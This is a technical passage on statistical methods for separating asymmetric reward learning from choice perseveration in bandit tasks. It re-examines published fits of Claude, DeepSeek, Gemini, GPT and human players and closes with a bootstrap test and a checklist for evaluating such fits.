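A tendency to repeat one's own choices predicts this too, because it has no effect after someone else's choice. A tendency to copy any machine in the history would give neither machine a net advantage over a whole casino, because the other player used both equally often. It could still briefly favour Machine H after an entry about Machine H, and this might appear in a fit as optimism about the other player's outcomes.

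The evidence that no such asymmetry existed is only moderate. Each run had 240 free choices in the casinos with another player, so the penalty for one extra learning rate can raise the simpler model's posterior probability to about 0.94 at most, even if the extra rate doesn't improve the fit at all. The average was 0.78, so in some runs separate rates for the other player's good and bad outcomes must have improved the fit noticeably.

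Attributing a choice to the model or to someone else can also affect whether the model repeats it when there are no rewards to learn from. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), language models answered a question, received advice and then answered again. They tended to stick with their first answer, but not when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. A difference between choices attributed to "you" and to "someone else" is therefore not enough to show that a model learns from rewards in a biased way.

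### The same estimates from near-optimal learners

Schubert and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on bandit tasks alone. They used meta-reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to earn more reward across thousands of different tasks. The weights then stay fixed, so the network must learn each new task in context. These agents earned more than either Claude or people, and fits to their choices gave the same three results: optimism about chosen machines, the reverse for unchosen ones, and no asymmetry for forced choices. Schubert and colleagues take this as a sign that asymmetric learning is rational in these tasks.

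Another explanation is that a near-optimal learner only looks asymmetric. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, fitted the usual model with two learning rates to an unbiased Bayesian player and still found both optimism and confirmation bias, because a Bayesian player's learning rate falls with experience. Suppose the player starts by considering every win probability equally likely, which matches how Schubert and colleagues drew the win probabilities for their training tasks. After w wins in n plays, the player's estimate is (w + 1) / (n + 2), and the next outcome moves it by 1 / (n + 3) of the prediction error. This rate is 1/3 for the first outcome and 1/12 for the tenth, whether the outcomes are good or bad.

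A player whose updates shrink in this way switches less than one with a constant learning rate. Asymmetric learning also reduces switching, as Godara points out, so adding it improves the fit of a model with constant learning rates.

This can also explain the forced choices. Unlike a forced choice, a free choice contains information about the values the player held just before making it. If the fitted values are slightly wrong, a free choice helps to predict the next one even after the fit accounts for its outcome. The trained agents thus resemble the bandit algorithms and the optimal player in the section on repetition terms, which had positive fitted repetition without any rule about repeating. Their behavior shows that Claude's pattern need not be harmful, but it doesn't identify the cause. Falling learning rates are a third possible cause, besides asymmetric learning and perseveration.

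Schubert and colleagues acknowledged that some "auxiliary computational process" might explain their results, but added that experiments on people had not yet supported such alternatives. That defence is weaker now because Vidal-Perez and colleagues found critical flaws in the methods researchers had used to separate asymmetric learning from perseveration. A meta-analysis cited in the published version of Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri's evolutionary simulations (2025) also detected both mechanisms in people.

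Schubert and colleagues also suggested two tests of the language model's internals. The first is to disable the neurons that encode negative prediction errors and check whether the optimism grows. A model that also perseverates would probably pass this test, because any player who stops responding to losses will switch less. The second is to swap the activations that encode positive and negative errors. This test is more informative because the swap should make an optimistic learner pessimistic, while a player who repeats regardless of outcome should keep repeating. Both tests require researchers to find such neurons first.

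### An inverse temperature at its upper limit

The equal-payoff bandit from the first section comes from a study that Wang and colleagues released in March 2026. DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 also played an unequal version, in which Planet X gave a reward 75% of the time and Planet Y 25%. Each model completed 200 runs of 100 trials in each version under four decoding settings.

Those settings combined a temperature with a top-p value. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least that value. The "strict" setting had a temperature of 0 and a top-p of 0.5, and the "moderate" setting had a temperature of 1 and the same top-p. When a model can only answer X or Y, the likelier letter nearly always has at least half the probability, so a top-p of 0.5 removes the other letter and makes the moderate setting almost as deterministic as the strict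 one. The remaining two settings kept all tokens, at temperatures of 1 and 2.

With equal payoffs and strict decoding, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 changed planets after 3% of losses and GPT-4.1 after 9%. The models almost never switched after wins. With unequal payoffs and strict decoding, the three models chose the better planet on 95% to 98% of trials and changed planets after 1% to 10% of losses.

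The unequal version can't separate learning from a label preference, because the better planet was always X and the models nearly always chose X first. A player who picked X every time without reading the history would win 75 times on average. Wang and colleagues report best totals between 72.7 and 74.2 for the three models.

Gemini-2.5 did much worse at a temperature of 2, with about 50 wins. Wang and colleagues attribute this to roughly 2% of its replies being invalid. That can't be the main reason, because 2% of 100 trials can account for at most about two lost wins. Gemini also chose the better planet only 65% of the time in that condition.

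Wang and colleagues fitted a Rescorla–Wagner model with one learning rate, initial values of 0 and an inverse temperature limited to between 0 and 5. For the equal-payoff bandit, the group learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22, and every inverse temperature was above 4.998. For the unequal version, the learning rates were between 0.17 and 0.33, and the inverse temperatures were close to 5, except for Gemini-2.5 at the highest temperature, where it was 0.93. They describe the models as slow learners with nearly deterministic choices, so that early luck becomes a lasting preference. They attribute the estimates near 5 to "genuine over-determinism" rather than a distortion caused by the limit.

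That is hard to accept for the equal-payoff bandit, where DeepSeek stayed 97% of the time. Staying that often requires log-odds of 3.48, so with an inverse temperature of 5, the current planet's value must exceed the other's by about 0.7. But if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a planet with a 25% chance of a win has an average value of about 0.25. Even if the other planet is still at its starting value of 0, the log-odds are only 1.25 and the predicted probability of staying is 0.78, so the fitted player would switch about seven times as often as DeepSeek did. At the highest fitted learning rate, raising the value from 0.25 to 0.7 takes four wins in a row, which happens about once in 256 attempts.

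In the unequal bandit, learned values can explain most of the persistence. Planet X is worth about 0.75, so while Planet Y's learned value is 0, a softmax with an inverse temperature of 5 gives a 0.98 probability of staying with Planet X.

This argument depends on how the fit coded rewards, which the paper doesn't state. The paper counts each win as 1 in its totals and assigns invalid replies a reward of 0. Other codings would also make the estimates hard to explain. If a win counted as 100 coins, an average lead of 25 coins would need an inverse temperature of only 0.14 to produce 97% staying. If losses counted as −1, a planet that gives a reward 25% of the time would average −0.5 and look worse than an untried one, which should lower the inverse temperature. The fit therefore probably coded wins as 1 and losses as 0, which the Stan code in the study's public repository should confirm or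 refute.

If it is correct, the model needed a higher inverse temperature than the limit allowed. An average lead of 0.25 would require an inverse temperature of about 14. With the inverse temperature at its limit, differences in persistence between runs can affect only the learning rate, which may be why Wang and colleagues found the learning rate so consistent for each model. They simulated choices from the fitted model but don't report comparing its switching rate with the real one. Later in the paper, they recommend adding perseveration to find out whether the ceiling reflects real determinism or a misspecified model. This describes what their fit can support more accurately than their earlier claim does.

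### Choices before the first reward

The equal-payoff results don't look like constant perseveration either. After a warm-up period, DeepSeek and Gemini-2.5 never switched in 62% to 67% of their runs. If every loss had carried the same 3% chance of a switch, at most about a sixth of the runs would have had no switches. The switches must have been concentrated in the early trials or in particular runs.

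Early outcomes probably mattered as well. Gemini-2.5 almost always started with X, but under strict decoding it chose X only 61% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 44 percentage points between runs. Many runs must therefore have left X early and stayed on Y. At a temperature of 0, runs diverge mainly because their rewards differ. This supports Wang and colleagues' idea that early luck sets the preference. It doesn't establish what maintains the preference afterwards, which could be slow learning, a choice trace that builds up, or a learning rate that falls with experience.

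Repetition before the first reward is a more direct test. If losses count as 0, values that start at 0 don't change until the first win, so the fitted model gives each planet a probability of 0.5 until then, whatever its learning rate and inverse temperature. If language models nearly always repeat their previous choice during this period, learned value can't be the reason. If they leave planet X after the first loss, they respond to losses, and the starting value of 0 is wrong.

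Suitable trials are common. When both planets give a reward 25% of the time, about 150 of the 200 runs in each condition (75%) have no reward after one trial, and about 84 (42%) have none after three. Each condition therefore has about 600 choices before the first reward. But under strict decoding these runs add little independent information, because runs with the same unrewarded history have the same prompt and should receive the same answer. The settings that keep all tokens are more useful. It would be better still to present a few such histories and read the probabilities of X and Y directly, where the provider makes them available.

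A preference for the letter X would also make a model keep choosing X before any reward. The test therefore needs runs with the letters swapped, or enough cases where the model has switched to Y without a reward and can either stay there or go back.

### DeepSeek's learning from losses

In the reversal study, Wang and colleagues fitted two learning models, neither of which has a repetition term. The first has separate learning rates for wins and losses, codes the outcomes as 1 and −1, and starts both planets' values at 0. The second also updates the unchosen planet as though it had produced the opposite outcome. A parameter, here called the counterfactual weight, sets the size of that update relative to the update for the chosen planet.

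| Player | Schedule | Rate for wins | Rate for losses | Inverse temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 0.421 | 0.026 | 3.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Random | 0.143 | 0.030 | 7.52 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Fixed | 0.250 | 0.260 | 7.42 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Random | 0.252 | 0.259 | 8.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 0.202 | 0.117 | 5.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 0.182 | 0.112 | 7.02 |
| People | Human experiment | 0.935 | 0.755 | 1.33 |

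The table gives the estimates from the version without counterfactual updating. Wang and colleagues interpret DeepSeek's pattern as extremely weak learning from losses. Under the fixed schedule, DeepSeek's learning rates imply an average learned value of 0.60 for a planet that loses 80% of the time, although that planet's average outcome is −0.60.

A repetition term could account for much of this gap between the rates. On the first trial, the prediction error is always 1 or −1. After that trial, DeepSeek's fitted parameters give log-odds of staying of 1.41 following a win and −0.09 following a loss. A player that learns equally from wins and losses, with a single learning rate of 0.22, the same inverse temperature and a stickiness parameter of 0.66, has the same log-odds.

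Repetition alone could explain DeepSeek's lose-shift rate of 0.035, but probably not its estimated inverse temperatures of 3.34 and 7.52. A player with a stickiness parameter of 3.3 that ignored outcomes would have the same lose-shift rate, but a long log of its choices should usually give an inverse temperature near 0, as with the player who repeated nine choices out of ten. Either rewards had some influence on DeepSeek's choices, or it kept returning to one planet for another reason, such as the planet's label. A refit should therefore include a label preference as well as a repetition term.

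The two DeepSeek rows also show how loosely these data determine the parameters. DeepSeek changed planet after losses at almost the same rate under both schedules, yet its estimated learning rate for wins fell by two-thirds and its inverse temperature more than doubled. These changes partly cancel because the log-odds of staying after a first win are the product of the two parameters, which is 1.41 under the first schedule and 1.08 under the second.

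With counterfactual updating, the difference between the schedules almost disappears for DeepSeek, whose learning rates for wins become 0.47 and 0.52 and whose inverse temperatures become 2.46 and 2.50. Under the fixed schedule, Gemini-3-Flash's learning rates go from nearly equal to 0.37 for wins and 0.14 for losses. Whether Gemini appears to learn asymmetrically therefore depends on whether the fitted model also updates the value of the planet Gemini didn't choose.

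Counterfactual updating doesn't control for repetition. When the learning rate for losses is close to 0, a win lowers the unchosen planet's value and a loss hardly raises it again. This makes staying more likely over time, which gives the model another way to fit a player who repeats choices.

Wang and colleagues describe the parameters as features of the model, not literal psychological quantities, and name "unmodelled action repetition biases that are not value-based" as a possible source of apparent determinism. They still suggest different remedies for different fitted mechanisms. For weak learning from losses, they propose prompting or training the language model to explain what a loss implies about the current state. If DeepSeek instead tends to repeat whatever its history contains, changing how the prompt presents that history might help more.

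### Relative values and familiar machines

Like Schubert and colleagues, Hayes and colleagues reported faster learning from outcomes that confirm a choice, but their choice rule has no repetition term. It does include a bias towards the machine listed first in the prompt, estimated at 1.18 log-odds. The order of the machines changed at random from trial to trial, so this position term can't capture repetition.

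Hayes and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral on five bandit tasks. The language models first chose repeatedly within fixed sets of machines and saw the outcome of every machine in the set. They then chose between new combinations without feedback. With the standard prompt, the average fitted learning rate was 0.48 for confirming outcomes and 0.17 for contradicting ones. Repetition could produce this difference in the same way as in Claude's second experiment. Hayes and colleagues note that a higher rate for confirming outcomes makes their fitted model repeat earlier choices.

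The main finding was a relative value bias, a tendency to judge a machine by how it compared with the others in its original set. One task paired a machine averaging $18 with one averaging $15, and a $21 machine with a $24 machine. A player with this bias may later prefer the $18 machine to the $21 machine because the $18 machine was the better one in its pair. A choice trace predicts the same mistake, because the player has probably chosen the $18 machine many times and the $21 machine only a few times.

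Repetition is unlikely to explain the whole bias, given how the models responded to a change in the prompt. When Hayes and colleagues added explicit comparisons between the outcomes, the share of choices that went to machines with higher relative value in that task rose from 72% to 93%. An ideal player would score 62.5%. Averaged over all tasks and models, training accuracy rose only from 75% to 82%, so the models' choice histories probably changed much less than their later preferences.

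Hayes and colleagues also examined the final hidden layer of Gemma-7b, a model without fine-tuning for chat. The difference in relative value predicted the activity of 3% of the layer's units with the standard prompt and 72% with the comparisons. The regressions had no predictor for how often the model had chosen each machine. Adding that predictor, and carrying a choice trace from the training phase into the later choices, would show how much of the remaining bias comes from familiarity.

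## Estimating learning and repetition together, and testing the result

Refitting the language-model data from the previous section would require a model with two learning rates and a repetition term. Researchers call the usual version the hybrid model. It is easy to write down and fit, but in a log of ordinary length some perseveration still appears as a difference between the learning rates, so the estimates need a further test.

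### The hybrid model as a procedure

The model learns each option's value V at separate rates for good and bad surprises, α₊ and α₋, and also keeps a gradual choice trace C with decay rate d. Its choice rule is the one already given for a choice trace:

P(k) ∝ exp(β · V(k) + κ · C(k))

The five parameters to estimate are α₊, α₋, β, d and κ. Papers on human learning usually use τ for d and φ for κ.

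Suppose α₊ = 0.6, α₋ = 0.3, β = 3, d = 0.4 and κ = 1, with values starting at 0.5 and traces at 0. The player chooses X and wins, which raises V(X) to 0.8 and C(X) to 0.4. The log-odds of choosing X again are 0.9 from value plus 0.4 from the trace, which gives a probability of 0.79. The player chooses X again and loses. V(X) drops to 0.56 while C(X) rises to 0.64, so value now contributes 0.18 to the log-odds and the trace contributes 0.64. The probability of choosing X a third time is 0.69, mostly because of the trace.

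Several other modeling decisions can change the estimates. Starting values should lie midway between a win and a loss unless there is a reason to choose otherwise. The decay rate d should be a free parameter, because fixing it at 1 reduces the trace to a one-step bonus. If the player sees what the unchosen option would have paid, that option's value needs updating too, with either the same two learning rates swapped or two additional ones. In a task with several casinos, each casino needs its own trace. For forced choices, Vidal-Perez and colleagues let the traces of both options decay, as if the player had chosen neither. Fitting a language model's choices also requires a constant term for each label and each list position, since otherwise a bias toward the letter F, for example, will be misattributed to κ or the learning rates.

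The choice rule is presumably misprinted in the September 2025 version of the paper by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, which matters for anyone copying the equations. The printed rule puts the value term and the trace term in two separate exponentials, which would give two equal options a probability of one third each, but the text describes a weighted sum.

The last decision is how to estimate the parameters. Maximum likelihood estimation uses only the observed choices. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation also multiplies the likelihood by a prior, a distribution that makes some parameter values more plausible than others before any data are considered. Priors prevent absurd estimates when logs are short, but here they also strongly affect the results.

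### A bias that a longer memory for choices removed

Michiyo Sugawara and Kentaro Katahira tested the hybrid model in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (2021). They first simulated several kinds of players: optimistic and pessimistic learners, each with and without perseveration, and perseverating players with equal learning rates. The hybrid model recovered the right pattern each time. For the perseverating players with equal learning rates, it greatly reduced the false asymmetry that appears when the fitted model has no choice trace.

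They then ran an online experiment and analysed data from 143 people. In each session, participants chose between pairs of unfamiliar symbols, with 24 trials per pair. In one pair, both symbols won equally often. In two pairs, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the last pair, the rates were 83% and 17%, and they swapped halfway through. Everyone played two sessions seeing only the outcome of their own choice and two seeing both outcomes. The table shows how many standard errors the average learning bias was from zero. For the sessions with both outcomes, this is the square root of the published F statistic, so it does not show the direction of the bias.

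| Fitted model | Own outcome shown | Both outcomes shown |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric learning, no repetition term | 4.7 | 12.5 |
| Asymmetric learning and a one-step term | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| Asymmetric learning and a gradual choice trace | 0.5 (below zero) | 0.9 |

When the model had no repetition term, people seemed to learn more from outcomes that favoured their choice. This bias remained when the model included a one-step repetition term but disappeared when it included a gradual trace of past choices. A one-step term reflects only the latest choice. When someone who has mostly chosen X tries Y once and then goes back to X, the term favours Y, so the model has to account for the return through its learning rates. Sugawara and Katahira doubted the evidence for asymmetric learning in an earlier study by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues because it had controlled only for the latest choice.

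They refitted that study's data, which came from 20 people in each feedback condition. With a gradual trace, the bias disappeared when people saw only the outcome of the option they chose. When they saw the outcomes of both options, it shrank but remained significant (p = 0.03), although neither of the two separate comparisons of learning rates was significant. In another dataset, 16 people who chose between safe and risky payments had seemed to learn more from bad surprises. This asymmetry remained in the hybrid model, where the weight on the trace was close to zero, so adding a trace doesn't automatically remove every asymmetry.

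The simulations are weaker support for the method than they look. Sugawara and Katahira recovered the parameters well from simulated sessions of 960 trials, but the real participants' sessions had only 96.

Palminteri answered with a larger reanalysis, *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2022). It covers nine experiments from four papers, including some critical of the bias, with 363 people and 126,192 trials. Adding gradual perseveration to the model significantly reduced the estimated bias towards outcomes that confirm a choice, but the bias remained in the combined data and was significant in most of the experiments. Palminteri concluded that it is a robust feature of human learning.

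That conclusion depends on the hybrid model removing all the effects of repetition from the learning rates. If any remain, the resulting artefact would look the same as a real bias.

### The false bias that remains

Vidal-Perez and colleagues checked this on data from the same four papers, which they counted as ten experiments. They fitted each participant's choices with a model that had a choice trace but only one learning rate. From each participant's estimates, they simulated 1,001 logs of the same task and fitted the hybrid model to them. The simulated players learned equally from good and bad surprises, so any gap between α₊ and α₋ had to be an artefact.

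MAP estimation with the usual priors produced a false confirmation bias in nearly every experiment. It also underestimated the weight on the choice trace, because it attributed part of the players' perseveration to the learning rates. But for simulated players with a real confirmation bias and no perseveration, the hybrid model did not produce a false tendency to repeat.

Priors made the false bias worse. The prior on κ was normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which pulls estimates of κ towards zero. In a separate recovery test, with simulated players who had both mechanisms, MAP underestimated κ by 0.29 on average and overestimated the gap between the learning rates by 0.031. Maximum likelihood, which uses no prior, underestimated κ by 0.13 and the gap by 0.013. But for players with equal learning rates, Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that maximum likelihood still gave a small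 false bias on average.

A prior of this kind suits language models particularly badly. A player who ignores outcomes needs a κ of about 3.3 to change planets as rarely after losses as DeepSeek did in the reversal study, and the prior makes 3.3 about 230 times less plausible than 0. Vidal-Perez and colleagues describe their prior as the one Sugawara and Katahira used, but Sugawara and Katahira report a variance of 5, which makes 3.3 only three times less plausible than 0. This difference may be one reason the two groups disagree about the same 143 people, though they also used different numbers of learning rates. When those people saw both outcomes, the hybrid fit with the narrow prior gave a significant confirmation bias, but the one with the wide prior did not.

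More data reduces the false bias, but removing it can take thousands of trials. Vidal-Perez and colleagues took the average estimates from one experiment with feedback on both options and simulated logs of 96 to 9,600 trials. With maximum likelihood fitting, the false bias fell quickly at first but stayed detectable until about 7,000 trials. The experiments they reanalysed usually had 200 to 400 trials. The estimate of α₊ was close to its true value after about 600 trials, while α₋ stayed too low until about 9,000. When the fitting used priors, a clean separation took around 100,000 trials.

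The figure of 7,000 trials depends partly on the number of simulated logs. There were 4,000 at each length, so even a tiny average error was statistically detectable. A fit to 3,000 trials may still be good enough to tell a large asymmetry from none. The 7,000 figure also comes from one set of human-like parameters, and a player who switches less often may need far more trials.

The size of the artefact depends on how much the player perseverates. Strong repetition produced a large false confirmation bias, whereas strong alternation produced only a small bias in the other direction. In a simulated population that leaned towards alternation on average, the strong repeaters still gave the group a false confirmation bias of 0.04. The same could happen when averaging over language models, since some alternate and others hardly ever switch.

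### A bootstrap test for real asymmetry

Because the hybrid model's estimates are biased, Vidal-Perez and colleagues compare them with the estimates that perseveration alone would produce, rather than with zero. They use a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model to show how an estimate behaves when that model is true.

1. Fit the model with one learning rate and a choice trace to each participant's log, using maximum likelihood.
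2. Simulate 1,001 new logs of the same task from each participant's estimates.
3. Fit the hybrid model to every simulated log and record α₊ − α₋. All of these gaps are false.
4. Put the gaps from all N participants into one pool, which then holds N × 1,001 of them.
5. Draw N gaps from the pool at random, take their average, and repeat this 10,000 times.
6. Fit the hybrid model to the real logs by the same method and average the real gaps. The p-value is the share of the 10,000 simulated averages that are at least as large.

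When Vidal-Perez and colleagues ran the test on simulated players with equal learning rates, it correctly found no asymmetry. A version based on MAP failed this check. The prior lowers the estimate of perseveration in step 1, so players simulated with that estimate repeat too little, and the false gap they produce for comparison is too small.

On the real data, confirmation bias was significant in 5 of the 10 experiments by the absolute measure, α₊ − α₋, and in 4 by the normalised measure, which divides that difference by the sum of the two rates. Only three experiments showed a significant bias by both measures. In the combined data, the bias was significant by both measures (p < 0.001), with an absolute size of about 0.1. These figures are from the first version of the paper. In a later version, retitled *Disentangling overlapping mechanisms in behavioral modeling*, Vidal-Perez and colleagues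 again conclude that some of the reported biases are fragile, while others hold up, including across studies.

The earlier approach, a hybrid fit with priors, found a significant bias in 6 experiments by the absolute measure and 8 by the normalised one. Under the bootstrap test, the absolute count was almost the same, but the normalised count was half as large. The bootstrap can also add a significant result. One experiment had no significant absolute bias in a direct maximum-likelihood fit but did have one under the bootstrap.

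The results are also closer to Sugawara and Katahira's than the dispute suggests. Both analyses covered Palminteri's two earlier datasets and the two from the online experiment, and both found a remaining bias only in the Palminteri dataset where participants saw both outcomes. People probably learn somewhat asymmetrically in some tasks, but much less than models without a choice trace estimate.

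A significant result rules out only the combination of equal learning rates and a choice trace of this form. Learning rates that fall with experience could still explain the result, since Godara found that they also produce a false asymmetry. Vidal-Perez and colleagues list falling rates among several other sources of inertia, along with random noise in the updates and learning that moves the values of the chosen and unchosen options in opposite directions. The same bootstrap can test each of these with a different model in step 1.

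### A task in which perseveration predicts no preference

A better experiment would need less statistical correction. One proposed sign of asymmetric learning is a preference for a gamble over a safe option with the same average payoff. In simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, perseveration pushed simulated players towards the safe option, so a preference for the gamble points to asymmetric learning or a taste for risk. But players preferred the gamble only when the gap between their learning rates was larger than people typically have, and with smaller gaps they preferred the safe option.

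Their own design uses four machines whose payoffs follow bell curves. The two good machines average 2 points and the two bad ones average 1. One good machine and one bad machine are variable, with a standard deviation of 1, and the other two are steady, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The player first makes 50 choices between the variable good machine and the steady bad one, and 50 between the steady good machine and the variable bad one, seeing both payoffs each time. The player then makes 50 choices between the two good machines and 50 between the two bad ones, without seeing the payoffs.

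A learner with equal rates values both good machines at about 2 and has no reason to prefer either. If α₊ is three times α₋ and both are small, the learned value of a machine the player always chooses settles about 0.44 standard deviations above its true average, or about 2.44 for the variable good machine and 2.22 for the steady one. Confirmation bias lowers the values of machines the player never chooses, to about 0.56 for the variable bad machine and 0.78 for the steady one. The player should therefore prefer the variable machine in the good pair and the steady machine in the bad pair. A player who simply likes risk would choose the variable machine in both pairs.

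Perseveration predicts no preference because the learning pairs are equally hard. In each, the averages differ by 1 and the combined spread is the same, so on average players choose the two good machines about equally often. Individual runs can differ, and a language model with a strong label preference would choose one machine more often, so an experimenter should swap the labels between runs and check the choice counts from the learning phase. Each test question should also follow the same learning history, without the earlier test answers, so the model can't copy them. Hayes and colleagues have already given language models tasks with this two-phase structure, so adapting the design would mostly mean changing the payoffs.

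### When repeating choices pays

These findings do not mean that perseveration is a defect. The evolutionary simulations by Hoxha and colleagues included seven environments without reversals, each with 160 trials in total. Players started with random parameters, and the simulation kept those that chose the better arm most often. In the table, "period" is the number of trials before a new pair of arms replaced the old one.

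| Chance of a reward from each arm | Period | Learning that evolved | Effect of past choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 95% | 20 | More from good surprises | Repetition |
| 25% and 75% | 20 | More from good surprises | Not consistent |
| 45% and 55% | 20 | More from good surprises | Alternation |
| 5% and 55% | 20 | More from good surprises | Not consistent |
| 45% and 95% | 20 | More from bad surprises in 64% of simulations | Repetition |
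| 25% and 75% | 5 | More from good surprises, with a larger gap | Alternation |
| 25% and 75% | 80 | More from good surprises | Repetition |

Hoxha and colleagues suggest that repetition helps over long periods because the player has probably found the better arm by then, and repeating that choice keeps it from overreacting to unlucky outcomes. With only five trials per pair, trying both arms matters more. Learning more from bad surprises helps when rewards are common, because losses are then rarer and more informative than wins.

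Repetition was a less reliable advantage than asymmetric learning. Even where it evolved on average, the results varied between simulations, and in the version published in *PNAS* in September 2025, Hoxha and colleagues still describe it as the less systematic and robust of the two. The simulated players also couldn't lower their learning rates as they gained experience, so repetition may have helped partly because it compensated for this limitation.

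Wang and colleagues gave language models a 100-trial bandit task in which one planet gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. This task is closest to the bottom row, so a moderate positive κ in it could reflect sensible behaviour. A reversal task needs its own comparison, for example with the best κ for a simulated player facing the same schedule.

### Fitting a language model

Trials from a language model are easy to collect, but another repeat from a model that nearly always repeats adds very little information. A model that stays 97% of the time makes about three switches in 100 trials, which is too few to estimate five parameters. Even the rate of staying is uncertain, with a 95% interval from roughly 91% to 99%. A good target for an experiment is several hundred switches per model, which takes at least 10,000 choices at that rate.

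Many runs of about 100 trials are better than one enormous run. Models tend to switch between options before settling on one, and each new run adds another period of switching. Short runs also require sending less text, because the experimenter resends the whole history for each choice. A hundred runs of 100 trials send about half a million lines of history, while one run of 10,000 trials sends about 50 million. Such a long run also differs from the task most studies use. At least half of the runs should contain a reversal, and the initially better option should be X in half of the runs and Y in the other half.

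It is better to fit all runs of a language model together than to treat them as independent participants. People differ in their learning rates, so it makes sense to fit each person separately, but runs with the same weights and prompt format should share one set of parameters. Schubert and colleagues fitted each of their 50 Claude runs separately, using 96 choices per fit. Averaging the 50 estimates doesn't remove the small-sample bias they share. A joint fit would have used all 4,800 choices. If some runs switch often and others never do, one set of parameters may fit badly, which is evidence that the fitted model lacks something, such as a label preference.

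Two hundred runs give a precise estimate for one model and one prompt but almost no evidence about language models in general, because the sample size for that question is the number of models, or arguably of model families. Intervals for a single model should come from resampling whole runs, since an early win can affect every later choice in its run. Varying the labels, their order and the cover story shows how far the estimates depend on the prompt.

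The natural decoding setting is temperature 1 with no tokens cut off, because the sampled choices then follow the language model's own probabilities. Temperature 0 hides how strong each preference is. When the language model answers with a single token, temperature divides the log-odds between two letters. Doubling the temperature should therefore halve both β and κ and leave α₊, α₋ and d unchanged. Running a second temperature tests the whole description with little extra effort. If the fitted learning rates change, the fitted model is misspecified.

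Recording token probabilities helps even more, where the provider makes them available. A model that stays with probability 0.97 and one that stays with probability 0.99 differ by 1.1 log-odds. Token probabilities show this difference from a single answer to each prompt, while telling the two models apart reliably from sampled letters takes roughly 770 choices from each. To use the probabilities in the fit, the fitted model's log-probability for each option is weighted by the language model's probability for that option, instead of by 1 for the chosen letter and 0 for the other. The probabilities of variants of the same letter, such as one with a space in front, need to be added together first.

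Reading the choice probability from the answer letter's probability doesn't work for a model that reasons before answering. Its reasoning has usually settled the choice by the time it writes the letter, so the letter's probability is close to 1 even if the model might choose differently on another attempt. To estimate the real choice probability, researchers have to give the model the same history many times and count its answers.

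After fitting the model, the researcher should simulate complete runs from the estimated parameters and compare them with the real runs on win-stay, lose-shift, perseveration length and the share of runs with no switch. Comparing how often the player returns to its old option right after a single switch also helps to distinguish a gradual trace from a one-step bonus. A comparison of simulated and real switching rates would probably have exposed the problem with the equal-payoff fit in the previous section.

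A joint fit makes the bootstrap simpler. The researcher fits the model with one learning rate, a choice trace and label terms to all runs, uses it to simulate the whole set of runs 1,000 times, and fits the hybrid model to each simulated set. Any gap between the learning rates in these sets is spurious, because the simulated players have only one. The researcher can then compare the gap in the real data directly with the 1,000 spurious gaps, without pooling participants. The test requires no further calls to the language model, and is worth repeating with simulated players whose learning rate falls with experience.

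### A checklist for judging a published fit

- Are there enough switches? A fit with fewer than about 50 per model can't say much about five parameters, however many trials there were.
- Does the model have a gradual choice trace with a free decay rate, alongside separate learning rates for good and bad surprises? A one-step term isn't enough.
- Does it include preferences for labels and positions, or did the experimenter at least swap these between runs and report the results separately?
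- What were the starting values, and how did the fit code a loss?
- Do the priors pull perseveration towards zero? Is any estimate at the edge of its permitted range?
- Is κ in log-odds or in units of reward? If it is inside the inverse temperature, it needs multiplying by β before any comparison.
- Did the researchers recover known parameters from simulated players who switch as rarely as the language model does, in logs of the same length?
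- Do simulations from the fitted model reproduce the real rates of switching after wins and after losses?
- For a claim of asymmetric learning, did they compare the gap with the one that a perseverating player with equal rates would produce? A significant difference from zero is not sufficient.
- What counts as a participant? A small p-value from 200 runs of one model supports a claim about that model with that prompt.
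- Can other people refit the choices? A log with every prompt, answer and reward, and preferably the token probabilities, is worth more than a table of fitted parameters.

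## Accurate prediction from choice history alone

Papers often report how well a fitted model predicts each next choice. A model can often predict choices well without any data on rewards, so high accuracy alone is not enough to conclude that the player learned from rewards.

### A baseline that ignores rewards

Every study needs to compare its model with one that predicts a repeat of the last choice. This baseline is the win-stay/lose-shift model with the same probability of staying after a win as after a loss. The best-fitting value is the observed share of repeats. If using separate probabilities for wins and losses doesn't predict new choices any better, the last outcome probably had little effect on the next choice.

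The usual score is the average negative log-probability of the choices actually made, measured in nats (natural-log units). Perfect prediction scores 0, and guessing evenly between two options scores ln 2, or 0.693. For a player who repeats the previous choice on 97% of trials, a baseline that assigns a 97% probability to repeating is right 97% of the time and scores 0.135. A reward-learning model with 97% accuracy on that player is no more accurate than the baseline.

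In *Evaluating the reliance on past choices in adaptive learning models*, Yechiam and Ert (2007) used another baseline, which gives each option a constant probability and so captures a fixed preference. They also proposed a way to measure how much of a learning model's accuracy comes from repeating past choices. The researcher keeps the player's real choices, replaces every payoff with the player's average payoff, and refits the model. The payoffs then contain no information about which option is better, so any remaining accuracy comes from past choices.

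The Rescorla–Wagner rule can still predict choices to some extent under these conditions. If values start at 0 and the constant payoff is positive, each choice of X raises V(X) toward that payoff, much as it would raise a choice trace. Yechiam and Ert used 48 people's choices among three options to compare this rule with one in which all values fade on every trial. The fading rule's predictions depended more on past choices. Reliance on payoffs, but not on past choices, was associated with parameters that also predicted the same person's choices under other conditions.

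### Players whose rule is known

Nobody knows how far the people in an experiment really relied on rewards. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, got around this by simulating the players. Each one makes 200 choices among four arms whose average payoffs drift independently between 0 and 100. The player learns values by the Rescorla–Wagner rule and gives each arm a score:

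score(a) = w · [V(a) − average V] / c + (1 − w) · s · L(a)

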